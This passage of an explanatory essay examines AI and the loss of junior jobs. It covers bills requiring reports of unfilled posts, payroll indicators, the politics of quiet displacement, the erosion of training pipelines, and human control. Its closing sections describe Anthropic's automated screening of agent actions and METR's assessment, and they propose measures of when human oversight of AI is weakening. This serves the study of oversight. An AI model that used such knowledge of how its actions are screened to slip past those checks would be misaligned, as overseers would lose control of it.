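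Employers often cite AI in announcements but not at all on New York's form, perhaps partly because investors may reward a company for automating and a labour department won't. But the two counts cover different employers and places, and Challenger counts jobs while the New York figure counts companies, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone misreported.

Challenger's tally may include some unfilled posts by accident. Blumenfeld mentions that Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If 7% of those workers left each year, four years without hiring would shrink the workforce by 25%, and nobody would lose a job. A company that did the same without announcing a target would not appear in the tally.

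### Bills that would count unfilled posts

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would cover part of what these sources leave out. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report positions occupied in the prior quarter that they had decided not to fill, if that decision was "substantially due" to AI taking over the work. The Labor Department would decide which other companies to include and would publish the results.

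The bank in the earlier example would have to report the analyst's post if AI was the main reason for dropping it, but not a post it never opened. If it had planned to expand its graduate intake from 100 to 150 and then kept it at 100 because of AI, it would not have to report the 50 posts it didn't add.

A delay in abolishing a post would create another gap. Suppose the analyst leaves in January, the bank puts the post on hold and a manager abolishes it in August. Nobody occupied the post in the prior quarter, so on a plain reading it never has to appear in a report. If the bank abolishes the post at once, it could appear twice, because the analyst occupied it both in the last quarter of the previous year and in January. The Labor Department could fix both problems with clearer rules.

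Unless the Secretary of Labor asked for more, the reports would include industry codes but not workers' ages, occupations or seniority, so they wouldn't show how many of the unfilled posts were junior. The bill also doesn't define "substantially" and sets no penalty for false or missing reports. It has been with a Senate committee since November 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

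New York's legislature went further in June, when both houses passed the State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), which its sponsors call the AI Labor Information Act. The bill would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many previously filled positions they had decided not to fill "due in full or in part" to AI. In early September, lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

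The difference between "substantially" and "in part" could be large. Say a company leaves 100 posts empty. AI is the main reason for 10 of them and a minor reason for 30, and a tight budget explains the other 60. The company would report about 10 posts under the federal bill and 40 under New York's.

The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, objects that companies can't separate AI from other causes. Its memo *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the bill and calls such tracking "operationally impossible". State senator George Borrello asked whether using ChatGPT for his marketing instead of hiring someone would count, as the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports. Under the bill's text, it would count only if someone had held the marketing job before.

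The lobby's objection has some force, especially for unfilled posts. A layoff has a date and usually a written justification, whereas a manager may never formally decide to leave a post empty. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, written for heads of human resources, also singles out unfilled positions as hard to attribute. It advises employers to tag their workforce actions, which would at least record a reason when the manager acts rather than months later.

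New York's bill includes a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to report, with 90 days to comply. That gives companies a reason to submit a form but not to make an honest estimate. The easiest way for a company to avoid bad publicity is to report a low number, which nobody outside the company can check.

### The Stanford and ADP indicators

Payroll records show what employers did, so they don't depend on the reasons employers give. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes a set of AI Economic Indicators, including a Canaries Dashboard that tracks employment by age group and AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update the main results of the ADP study there every month.

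The main advantage of payroll data is speed. The August 2026 revision of the study used payrolls up to June, while Meng and Chen's November 2026 paper had Census Bureau hiring records only up to the end of 2025. If young people's employment in exposed jobs suddenly recovered or collapsed, the dashboard would probably show it months before the government's records did.

The dashboard has the same limits as the study, including a sample with a larger share of AI-exposed occupations than national surveys have. If the gap widened from 19% to 22%, that would show that young workers in exposed jobs had fallen further behind their peers, but not how many posts employers had dropped or whether AI was the reason.

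### Linking AI use to hiring records

Better data could come from joining records that already exist. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank proposed linking businesses' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages at a Senate hearing in July 2026. She also suggested adding occupations to the wage records that employers already report. Those records would show, for example, that the number of junior analysts at a bank had fallen from 40 to 30, even if the bank didn't explain why.

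Linked records would also weaken the incentive to misreport, because a company risks much less by reporting that its accountants use AI than by reporting that AI eliminated a job. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect on hiring without relying on companies to attribute it.

The hearing was on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill that would add questions about workplace AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to volunteer data on their AI adoption. The survey questions look more useful, because the companies that volunteer data may be the ones with good news about jobs.

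Records of replacement decisions would make an effect much easier to detect. Suppose firms without AI refill 80% of the posts that juniors leave, and firms with AI refill 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher needs about

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 2.8² / 0.10² ≈ 294

departures in each group. The real number would be higher, because posts at the same firm depend on the same budget. Even so, a few dozen large employers could probably supply enough cases, whereas a national household survey struggles to detect a 10% fall in young people's employment.

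A refill rate covers only posts that someone has already held. To find out how many new junior posts firms would have opened without AI, researchers would need hiring plans written before the firms adopted it. Few firms are likely to have kept such plans in a form that outsiders can compare, so researchers would still have to estimate these missing hires from a comparison group.

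## Does displacement without layoffs stay politically quiet?

Unfilled posts barely show up in official statistics, but people may still feel the loss and let it affect how they vote. The argument about disempowerment depends on people staying quiet, but Jedlička expects social conflict.

### Why nobody might complain

Suppose 600 graduates apply for the 150 analyst posts that a city's banks fill each year. If the banks cut their intake to 90, they reject 510 people instead of 450. Sixty of those 510 would have been hired without the cut, but nobody knows which 60. Each rejected applicant had a 450/510 chance, or about 88%, of being rejected anyway, whereas an analyst who is dismissed knows they lost their job to the cut.

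A mass dismissal also happens at a known time and place, so reporters can cover it and politicians can visit. The rejected graduates have no employer or union in common, and most of them have never met. The banks' existing staff, who might have spoken up for them, still have their jobs. Young people also vote less than older people, so politicians have less reason to look for the problem.

*Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviews research on how new technology affects voters. Gallego and Kurer suggest that technology may get so little attention in politics because automation is usually gradual, and gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden ones, such as the opening of trade with China. They do not test this explanation. Party manifestos rarely discuss technology, and those that do mostly propose to speed up its adoption.

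### Workers who kept their jobs

*Distributional consequences of technological change* (Kurer and Gallego, 2019) gives some support to the claim that existing workers have little to protest about. It uses British household surveys from 1991 to 2015, which cover 66,267 people. It compares each person's first recorded occupation with their situation at the last interview, on average 4.8 years later.

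| Situation at last interview | Started in routine work | Started in high-skilled non-routine work | Started in low-skilled non-routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of work | 64.3% | 80.2% | 73.3% |
| Another kind of work | 23.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Unemployed | 3.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Retired | 8.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% |

Routine work was shrinking throughout, but routine workers were no more likely to become unemployed than low-skilled workers in other jobs. Of those who switched, slightly more moved up than down. The average age of routine workers rose because fewer young people were joining them. Kurer and Gallego conclude that routine work declined mainly because fewer people entered it.

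The figures probably make the decline look gentler than it was. Someone who lost a routine job and found another before the last interview counts as having stayed. The table also has no row for people who stopped working because of disability or for other reasons. That could matter because one American study in Gallego and Kurer's review found that six in ten workers displaced by robots left the labour force.

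Workers who kept their jobs were not necessarily content either. As industries invested in computing, pay rose for everyone, but nearly twice as much for high-skilled non-routine workers as for the rest. Only the high-skilled group became more satisfied with their jobs.

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) tracks the politics of routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as they stayed in routine work, moved to other work or lost their jobs. Support for right-wing populist parties came from a sense of losing social standing, not from unemployment or acute hardship. Workers who became unemployed tended to stop voting. An earlier conference version reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they moved up or down. *Who is left behind* also finds that a loss of economic status, as distinct from worse finances, drives votes for the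 populist right.

These results count against the argument that unfilled posts stay politically quiet, because the people who kept their jobs were the ones who turned to protest parties. They also complicate the assumption that layoffs cause a political reaction. If the people who lose their jobs drop out of politics, the reaction may come from neighbours, unions and journalists instead.

Experienced accountants and programmers may not react to AI as routine workers did to computers. Their employment has grown while junior employment has fallen. If their pay and standing rise too, they may behave more like what Gallego and Kurer call "ordinary winners". In Britain, workers whose wages rose gradually with investment in technology became more likely to vote for the governing party. In the ADP payroll data, however, pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs than for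 those in other jobs. If experienced workers come to feel that software has made their expertise less valuable, Kurer's results suggest that they won't stay politically quiet even if they keep their jobs.

### People who never got the job they expected

Kurer and Gallego's British study says little about the people whom employers did not hire. They acknowledge this, and raise the possibility that future entrants could be numerous enough to create a backlash. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, come closer to testing it. Using German household data, they predict the occupational status each person could have expected from their father's education and job and from their own school grades, region and other early characteristics. They then calculate

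status discordance = actual status − predicted status

On an invented scale from 0 to 100, a doctor's son with good grades might have a predicted status of 70. If he takes a shop job with a status of 35, his discordance (actual minus predicted status) is −35. People with negative scores were more likely to abstain, less likely to identify with mainstream parties and more likely to support radical ones. Kurer and van Staalduinen expected those from privileged homes to turn to the radical left and those from poorer homes to the radical right. By that reasoning, graduates who can't find graduate work would move left.

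The study doesn't isolate people who missed out because of technology, and the predicted status is an estimate, since nobody asked these people as children what they expected. It also finds both radical voting, which puts pressure on governments, and abstention, which removes it, so a disappointed generation could be very unhappy and still have little influence.

Some research in Gallego and Kurer's review tries to count people who never entered a trade. Anelli and colleagues reason that automation may have hurt a shop worker if the local factory would once have hired people like her. They estimate which jobs a person would probably have held before automation, then combine this with how automatable those jobs are and how quickly robots spread in the region to give each person a score. Across 13 Western European countries, people with higher scores gave more support to the radical right.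 This is probably the most relevant historical evidence that missing jobs can change votes, although the score doesn't separate people who lost factory jobs from people who never got one.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI across 26 European countries were more likely to support radical right parties. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show a reaction to chatbots or to a fall in junior hiring.

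### Whether voters blame the technology

People may direct their anger about lost opportunities at something other than the cause. Gallego and Kurer argue that voters often blame immigration or trade for losses that technology caused. Foreign competitors and migrants are easier to resent than a machine, and politicians can offer border controls and tariffs as simple remedies. They cite research by Wu in which workers at higher risk of automation were more hostile to free trade and immigration but had no distinctive views on spending on technology. In an experiment by Rodrik and di Tella, people supported trade protection more after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to technology.

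If that happens with AI, a fall in junior hiring could help to bring down a government without anyone discussing it. But young Americans already seem to see AI as a threat. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), a survey of people aged 18 to 29, found widespread financial insecurity and distrust of institutions. According to SAN's *Americans under 30 are facing strain and distrust in institutions*, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. 44% expected AI to reduce opportunities, and 14% expected it to increase them. Allwork.Space's *Gen Z Sees AI As A Bigger Job Threat Than Immigration* (2025) reports that they saw AI as a bigger threat to jobs than either immigration or outsourcing.

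This is good evidence that people aren't overlooking AI the way they overlooked earlier automation, but it doesn't show that young people are right about what happened to their own job applications.

### The November 2026 midterms

In the Harvard poll of October 2026, only 33% of young Americans said they would definitely vote in the midterm elections, compared with 40% before the 2018 and 2022 midterms, according to Yang and Xu (2026), in *Economic anxiety, political doubts shape young Americans' midterm choices*. The 27% turnout among people aged 18 to 29 was still the second-highest youth turnout in a midterm for 30 years, according to Sara Suzuki of CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, in Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026).

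Nearly three quarters of young people still didn't vote, but those who did changed sides in large numbers. *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year* (Swenson, Rankin and Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports that about three quarters of voters under 30 in the AP Voter Poll backed their local Democratic candidate for the House. Two years earlier, voters under 30 had split roughly evenly between the presidential candidates. CIRCLE's figure for 2026 is lower, at 66%, but shows the same shift toward Democrats. Parties have reason to compete for voters who switch this readily, even if many people their age don't vote.

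Junior hiring is much harder to find among young voters' reasons. They named the economy and jobs as their top issue, followed by healthcare and the war in Iran. The first category covers grocery prices as well as difficulty finding work, so we can't tell from it how many people were thinking about entry-level posts.

*Pre-midterm polls signal youth vote U-turn* (Lotz and Talev, 2026) reports a late October poll by Generation Lab that asked 919 college students and recent alumni to name the biggest threat facing America. AI was a separate category in the poll.

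| Biggest threat facing America | Share of students and recent alumni |
|---|---|
| President Trump | 33% |
| Cost of living and income inequality | 25% |
| Political extremism | 16% |
| Government spending | 5% |
| AI | 4% |
| Climate change | 4% |
| Immigration and the border | 4% |

Only about 37 of the 919 people chose AI, although this is the group with the most to lose from a fall in graduate hiring. The question allowed one answer and asked about the country, so someone who feared for their own career could still have chosen Trump or the cost of living. Together with the Harvard results, the poll suggests that many young people worry about AI and jobs but few rank AI as the top political issue.

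Interviews show how the worry blends into a more general discontent. Ganun and Riccardi (2026), in *Despair over future fuels political anxiety for college students*, describe an economics student at Michigan State University who had failed to get an internship in three years and supported a slate of anti-establishment Democrats. They name the Iran war and anxiety about AI among the forces behind such candidates. Yang and Xu, of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, met an urban planning graduate who took five or six months to find a full-time job and blamed a transfer of wealth from the bottom to the top. Neither man could point to a particular post that an employer had decided not to fill.

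AI did become a visible campaign issue through data centres. Swenson and colleagues report that some young voters cited data centre projects in their communities, and Fortune also reported that the winner of the Texas governor's race had promised a data centre freeze. Unlike an unfilled post, a data centre has an address, a developer and a permit that officials can refuse, so this pattern fits the argument that displacement without layoffs stays politically quiet.

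### Hiring losses or headlines

Concern among young people is too widespread to come only from those who have missed out on a job. In the ADP payroll data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by just 1.9% by June 2026, but 59% of young people already saw AI as a threat in late 2025. Most of them must have been reacting to forecasts, news reports, friends' experiences or their own use of chatbots. That isn't irrational, since the question was about future prospects, but it means concern can't be used to measure lost posts.

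We can't tell from the timing of the polls what caused the worry. The first version of the ADP study appeared in August 2025, a few months before the Harvard results, so young people could have been responding to a real fall in hiring or to the publicity about it. The Generation Lab poll came at the end of a three-month lull, when employers were attributing fewer announced layoffs to AI. If headlines drive concern, the same poll in November, when those announcements jumped, might have found more than 4%.

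If people react to hiring itself, political pressure should build as long as junior posts stay empty. If they react to publicised layoffs, employers can avoid most of that pressure by letting posts lapse, and public concern may fade during the period when attrition does the most damage.

### Protection for incumbents

Even a strong political reaction may not help beginners. The federal Clarity Act and New York's similar bill show that some politicians have noticed unfilled posts, but both bills would only collect information, not pay anyone to hire or train beginners.

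Workers who feel threatened don't necessarily want policies that would help beginners. Gallego and Kurer cite an eight-country survey in which people who thought a machine might take over their job were more supportive of spending on unemployment benefits, but not of spending on education or on programmes that help people into work. Research using other measures of risk mostly agrees, although one study finds more demand for such programmes. In the United States, unemployment benefits generally require recent earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim them.

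Making dismissal harder can move the loss to entrants. Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers needs to shrink to 900, and 150 people will leave anyway. It would like to bring in some new skills, so it plans to dismiss 40 people and hire 90:

1,000 − 150 − 40 + 90 = 900

A new law then makes dismissal prohibitively expensive. The firm reaches the same size by hiring only 50:

1,000 − 150 + 50 = 900

Forty incumbents keep their jobs, but there are forty fewer openings for applicants. The law looks like a success because layoffs fall, and the people who would have been hired don't know they missed out.

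The law could also reduce hiring before any cuts begin. In the earlier example based on Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, a firm that expects to dismiss workers later faces an effective cost of $69,500 for each hire. If the law raises the cost of a dismissal from $10,000 to $20,000, the effective cost becomes

$60,000 + 0.95 × $20,000 = $79,000

With the same production function as before, the firm starts with about 23% fewer workers, but only if it expects layoffs. The higher cost would also prevent some layoffs, so total employment might not fall by that much.

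There is some evidence of this trade-off. Parolin, whom Gallego and Kurer cite, finds that in American regions and industries with strong unions, routine workers' earnings held up but routine occupations lost a larger share of employment. This fits Huetsch's account of unions and automation, though entrants to German factories fared worse where unions were weak.

Protecting existing workers from layoffs may not reduce their political discontent. Gallego and Kurer cite Gingrich's finding that workers exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populist parties in countries with stricter employment protection or more generous early retirement. If status matters more than money, as Kurer argues, a guarantee against dismissal does not address much of their grievance.

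### Paying employers to take beginners

A hiring or apprenticeship subsidy would directly address the entrants' problem. In the earlier training example, training a beginner would cost a firm $30,000, but the firm valued the training at only $25,000 because AI might make the skill obsolete. A $6,000 subsidy would be enough to get the firm to fill the post.

The difficulty is that the government would also pay for beginners whom firms would have hired anyway. If firms would have taken on 1,000 without help and the subsidy adds 100, the cost of each extra job is

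1,100 × $6,000 / 100 = $66,000

Subsidizing only hires above last year's number would be cheaper, but it would do nothing for a firm that might otherwise cut its intake from 100 to 50 and that a broader subsidy could persuade to hire 90. Subsidies also have a political disadvantage, because some of the people they help will never know that they owe their jobs to the policy.

### What a quiet loss would look like

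Young people can be unhappy, and people can debate AI vigorously, without anyone discussing junior hiring. A useful test would compare places where young people lost jobs through layoffs, places where they lost a similar number through unfilled posts, and places where they lost few or none.

| What happens where employers leave posts unfilled | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Votes, turnout and legislation look like those in places with no loss | The loss is politically quiet |
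| Young people vote less | The loss causes discontent but little pressure |
| Young people change their votes, mainly over prices or immigration | The loss affects politics, but under another name |
| Candidates campaign on junior jobs and pass measures for entrants | The loss is not quiet |

Existing polls are too small for this. The October Harvard poll had 2,024 respondents, or about 40 per state, so its margin of error in an average state is roughly 15 percentage points. The AP Voter Poll covers more than 100,000 people. If a tenth of them are under 30, it has about 200 young voters per state and a margin of around 7 points, but it excludes people who didn't vote. This would probably take several years of data on both voters and non-voters.

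Researchers would also need to ask the same questions every month and match the answers to local payroll records, to tell whether people are reacting to changes in hiring or to news of layoffs. If worry about AI jumps after a well-known company announces layoffs, even in places where junior hiring hasn't changed, people are responding to the announcement. A rise in worry where junior hiring has fallen but no company has announced layoffs would show that people can notice posts disappearing without a layoff.

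## Do fewer junior posts mean less human decision-making?

A firm can leave half its junior posts empty and still have a person approve every decision. But a shortage of juniors could weaken human control. Too few people might become experts, machines might take over the small decisions juniors used to make, and institutions might lose people who could refuse an order or expose wrongdoing.

### A decade of full senior ranks

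Suppose a profession recruits 100 beginners a year. After ten years it promotes half of them, who work for another 20 years, and the rest leave. The yearly intake then falls by 40%, to 60, and stays there.

| Year | Juniors | Promotions that year | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 600 | 30 | 900 |
| 20 | 600 | 30 | 800 |
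| 30 | 600 | 30 | 600 |

The number of seniors doesn't change for the first ten years, because everyone who comes up for promotion joined before the cut. It then starts to fall, and the decline is slow to reverse. If the profession went back to recruiting 100 people a year in year 16, it would still promote too few to replace departing seniors until year 26, and the number of seniors would fall to 700.

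The table assumes that employers never react. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that do. When AI makes staff more productive, these firms freeze junior hiring, run short of seniors later and then recruit heavily. The ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. People who enter the workforce during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who enter just after it benefit from the shortage. This makes a permanent collapse less likely, but employers still can't train experienced staff in the same year they find they need them.

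### Who learns from whom

Expertise can decline even when every beginner has a job. In the June 2026 version of his model, Ide divides working life into two periods. People start as novices and then become experts, with exactly the same skill as the expert they worked for. Machines do some of the routine tasks, and novices do the rest.

If each expert needs four novices and there are as many experts as novices, only the best quarter of experts can hire, and they train the whole next generation. If automation then reduces the need to two novices per expert, the best half of experts can hire. Every novice still has a job and output rises immediately, but half the novices now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to train anyone.

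The loss accumulates, because those novices later become mentors. Suppose skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few experts are far better than the rest. Ide's equations then imply that skill grows each generation by a factor of

n^(1/θ)

where n is the number of novices per expert and θ is higher when the best experts stand out less. With θ at 4, a fall in n from four to two cuts growth from 41% to 19% a generation.

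Novices would benefit from preventing this, but they can't pay to do so. Suppose training with a leading lawyer would raise a novice's later earnings by $200,000, but using a machine would save the lawyer $50,000 compared with taking on even an unpaid novice. A novice with enough money would pay the lawyer $50,000 for the place. In the model, however, novices have no savings, and nobody will lend to them because a lender can neither verify nor repossess know-how. The lawyer therefore automates the work, and later cohorts, who had no say in the decision, learn from less skilled people.

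AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saved the leading lawyer enough time to run three cases with two novices each, six novices instead of four would learn from that lawyer. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but that evidence doesn't yet show where the affected juniors went. His assumption that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly is extreme, although he relaxes it in an extension.

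### When junior work no longer pays for training

Firms are reluctant to pay for training in skills that an employee can take to a rival. Junior work has eased this problem by bringing in income while the employee learns. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which lets it recover the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

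Garicano and Rayo model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Their trainees can't pay for training or credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. The result depends on the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and the career may collapse.

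A stripped-down version shows where e comes from. A trainee works for knowledge alone, and the firm passes it on just slowly enough that staying is always worth it. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained worker, T the years of training and r the rate at which people discount the future. The trainee's work is then worth

T × Y × e^(−rT)

to the firm on the first day. Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but it has to start with a less productive trainee. The best length is 1/r years, and the trainee's starting output is Y/e. If AI can already do work at that level for almost nothing, training has to start higher and so ends sooner. The table uses a discount rate of 10% and holds Y fixed.

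| Trained worker's output relative to a novice who just beats AI | Years of training | Firm's gain, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 41% |

In this version at least, training does not stop abruptly at e, because a firm stops only when the gain no longer covers the cost of hiring and teaching. For many firms, that point could be well below e. AI can also raise Y by making trained people more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between AI's effect on basic work and its effect on advanced work.

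Expertise can become scarcer even if trainees can borrow. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models this with perfect labour and credit markets. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, so people who care more about income now than later become less willing to enter the career. If juniors earn $40,000 and seniors $60,000, and people count later income at half its value, the career is worth $70,000 to them. In the model, a 5% fall in junior pay raises senior pay by about 3.5%, and the career's value drops to about $69,000. Much better automation would make the career more attractive. If it cut junior pay to $10,000, senior pay would rise to about $151,000 and the career would be worth about $86,000.

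They also find that American industries lost more jobs where robots and software mainly replaced junior tasks. That fits the model, but it isn't evidence about how much anyone knew.

### Software engineers in South Korea

Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed 14 people in March 2026. Six were software engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates preparing to enter the field. Most of the senior engineers said AI let them do work they would once have handed to a beginner, such as fixing small bugs and writing documentation. A start-up founder had let many junior engineers go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He had learned the trade through the same menial work, and he said nobody had an answer to who would become the next senior.

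The students' accounts suggest the problem may begin before anyone applies for a job. One student got the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he relied less on ChatGPT. He had started using it because classmates who did were getting nearly perfect marks. A student and a senior both said what was missing was knowledge of how work should *not* be done, which people also need to reject bad answers from AI.

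A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there still did much the same work, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work in large firms, though a single interview is weak evidence.

The study shows how the loss might happen, but not how often it does. Yu and Moon found their interviewees through personal and professional networks and didn't test anyone's skills. None of the younger group had started their careers, so their accounts are mostly about university.

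### Other ways to get experts

AI may help juniors learn faster. If training in the earlier table took six years instead of ten and people retired at the same age, seniors would serve for 24 years. Thirty promotions a year would then sustain 720 seniors instead of 600, still far short of 1,000. Faster learning helps more if fewer juniors leave before they qualify as a result. In Friebel and colleagues' equations, if 10% of juniors leave each year, doubling the yearly chance of qualifying from 10% to 20% raises the share who ever become senior from 47% to 64%.

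However, people who work faster with AI don't necessarily learn faster. Friebel and colleagues cite research by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to AI improved students' performance while they used it but lowered their scores on exams they took without it.

Mid-career entry could fill part of the gap. The profession in the example would need 20 experienced entrants a year from related work outside the profession. Hiring within it would only move the shortage, as when a law firm recruits a partner from a rival. The entrants would lack some of the knowledge that insiders have.

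Kellogg Insight reports that trainees could repay their employer by accepting lower pay for longer, or governments could subsidise training. Rayo prefers to improve education so that graduates start out more useful than AI alone. The Korean interviews suggest this would be hard, because universities would first have to stop students from using AI to do the difficult parts of their courses.

The profession may need fewer seniors in future. If AI lets 600 people do the work of 1,000, clients lose nothing and the shortage disappears. That would solve the economic problem, but humans could still be making fewer of the decisions. The need for seniors may have fallen because each one now relies on AI for judgements that people used to make.

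### Who reads the case first

Junior staff rarely make the final decision, but they often decide which options reach the person who does. Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 grant applications. Junior staff reject 700, and a senior committee chooses among the other 300. If the foundation leaves the junior posts empty and uses AI for the first sort, the same committee still makes every award, but no person reads the 700 applications rejected before that stage.

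Final approval can also become less thorough, even if a manager still signs every decision. A manager who spends five hours a day checking 20 recommendations has 15 minutes for each. If AI produces 200 recommendations, the same five hours allow 90 seconds each.

South Korean software firms come closest to a documented example. Yu and Moon report that major technology companies have largely suspended open recruitment of junior engineers and that, according to their interviews, senior engineers use AI for the work those juniors would have done. The senior engineers still judge whether the code is right. The start-up founder's case differs because he dismissed people instead of leaving posts unfilled.

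Hiring records can't show whether the same thing is happening in government. They might show that a benefits office employs fewer caseworkers, but not whether software now sorts the claims or whether an official reads the ones it rejects.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised Claude, which was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

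About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic says it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000 actions. Screening every decision by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 17,000 full-time staff. Software must therefore do nearly all of the screening, though people may set the rules and handle the difficult cases.

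Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. One evaluator, METR, has already studied how much AI speeds up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

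Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the technology and its staff know it better than almost anyone. Its figures show that a company can delegate a great deal to AI within months, but not that unfilled posts caused this, because they don't include how many researchers Anthropic would have hired without Claude.

### People who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states stay aligned with human interests partly because they rely on people to carry out orders. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse commands. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. Leaders may want to automate these jobs because AI systems under their control would not object out of personal conviction or build a rival power base.

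Numbers matter here, because it takes only one person to leak a document. If n people know about an abuse and each has an independent chance p of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, the chance is 64% for an office of 50 people, 45% for 30 and 10% for five. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only a guide. Juniors may also be less willing than seniors to risk their careers because they have only just started, or more willing because they have less to lose.

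Refusal also works by withholding labour, so its force depends on how easily an employer can replace the person who refuses. If AI can process visas, an immigration officer who refuses to process them has little leverage, even if the office is fully staffed. A hiring freeze without AI leaves fewer officers but gives each of them more leverage, because the government needs each one more. The number of unfilled posts is therefore a poor measure of this kind of power unless we also know whether a machine can do the work.

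The argument applies mainly to governments, but the evidence of falling junior employment is strongest for private-sector offices. Kulveit and colleagues also support their claim mostly with history and political theory, not with cases in which AI has replaced officials who might have refused.

Officials' discretion doesn't always protect the public. They can use it to take bribes, favour their own group or obstruct a policy that people voted for. Automated systems can leave detailed logs, which might help a court or journalist uncover an abuse that loyal staff would have hidden. The logs help only if the people giving the orders can't delete them or keep them secret.

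### Setting goals and carrying them out

Many people would say that having fewer junior posts doesn't affect who is in charge. A minister doesn't lose authority when the ministry employs fewer clerks, and a company's board can set its direction whether people or machines do the work.

Data on how people use AI to write software gives this view some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better.

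Decisions about how to pursue a goal can matter as much as the goal itself. If a minister asks for a 10% cut in benefit fraud, someone must still decide which claims look suspicious and what happens to a claimant who misses a letter. Those choices determine who loses money. When caseworkers make them, thousands of people shape the policy. If a single system replaces the caseworkers, the minister may have more control than before, but only if the ministry has people who can understand the system and change it.

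The division of labour may not last either. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with that of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next experiment is a much narrower decision than setting a company's purpose, but it makes up much of a research leader's work.

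Setting goals well also takes expertise. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that AI helps much less with unprecedented cases, where the user's own knowledge largely determines whether it helps at all. A board without experienced staff can keep its legal authority, but it would struggle to recognise when a system was pursuing the wrong goal. The counterargument is right that headcount doesn't measure authority, but it is weaker if nobody is learning enough to exercise that authority in 20 years' time.

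### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. Researchers would need figures from inside individual offices to connect such measures to junior posts.

| Measure | What to record | Sign of a loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rights | Which decisions need a person's approval, and who can stop or reverse the rest | More decisions take effect before anyone has looked at them |
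| Override rate | How often reviewers change what AI recommends | Reviewers miss most of the errors that testers plant |
| Qualified reviewers | How many people can do the work without AI and have time to check it | Fewer people can do it, or each has many more cases |

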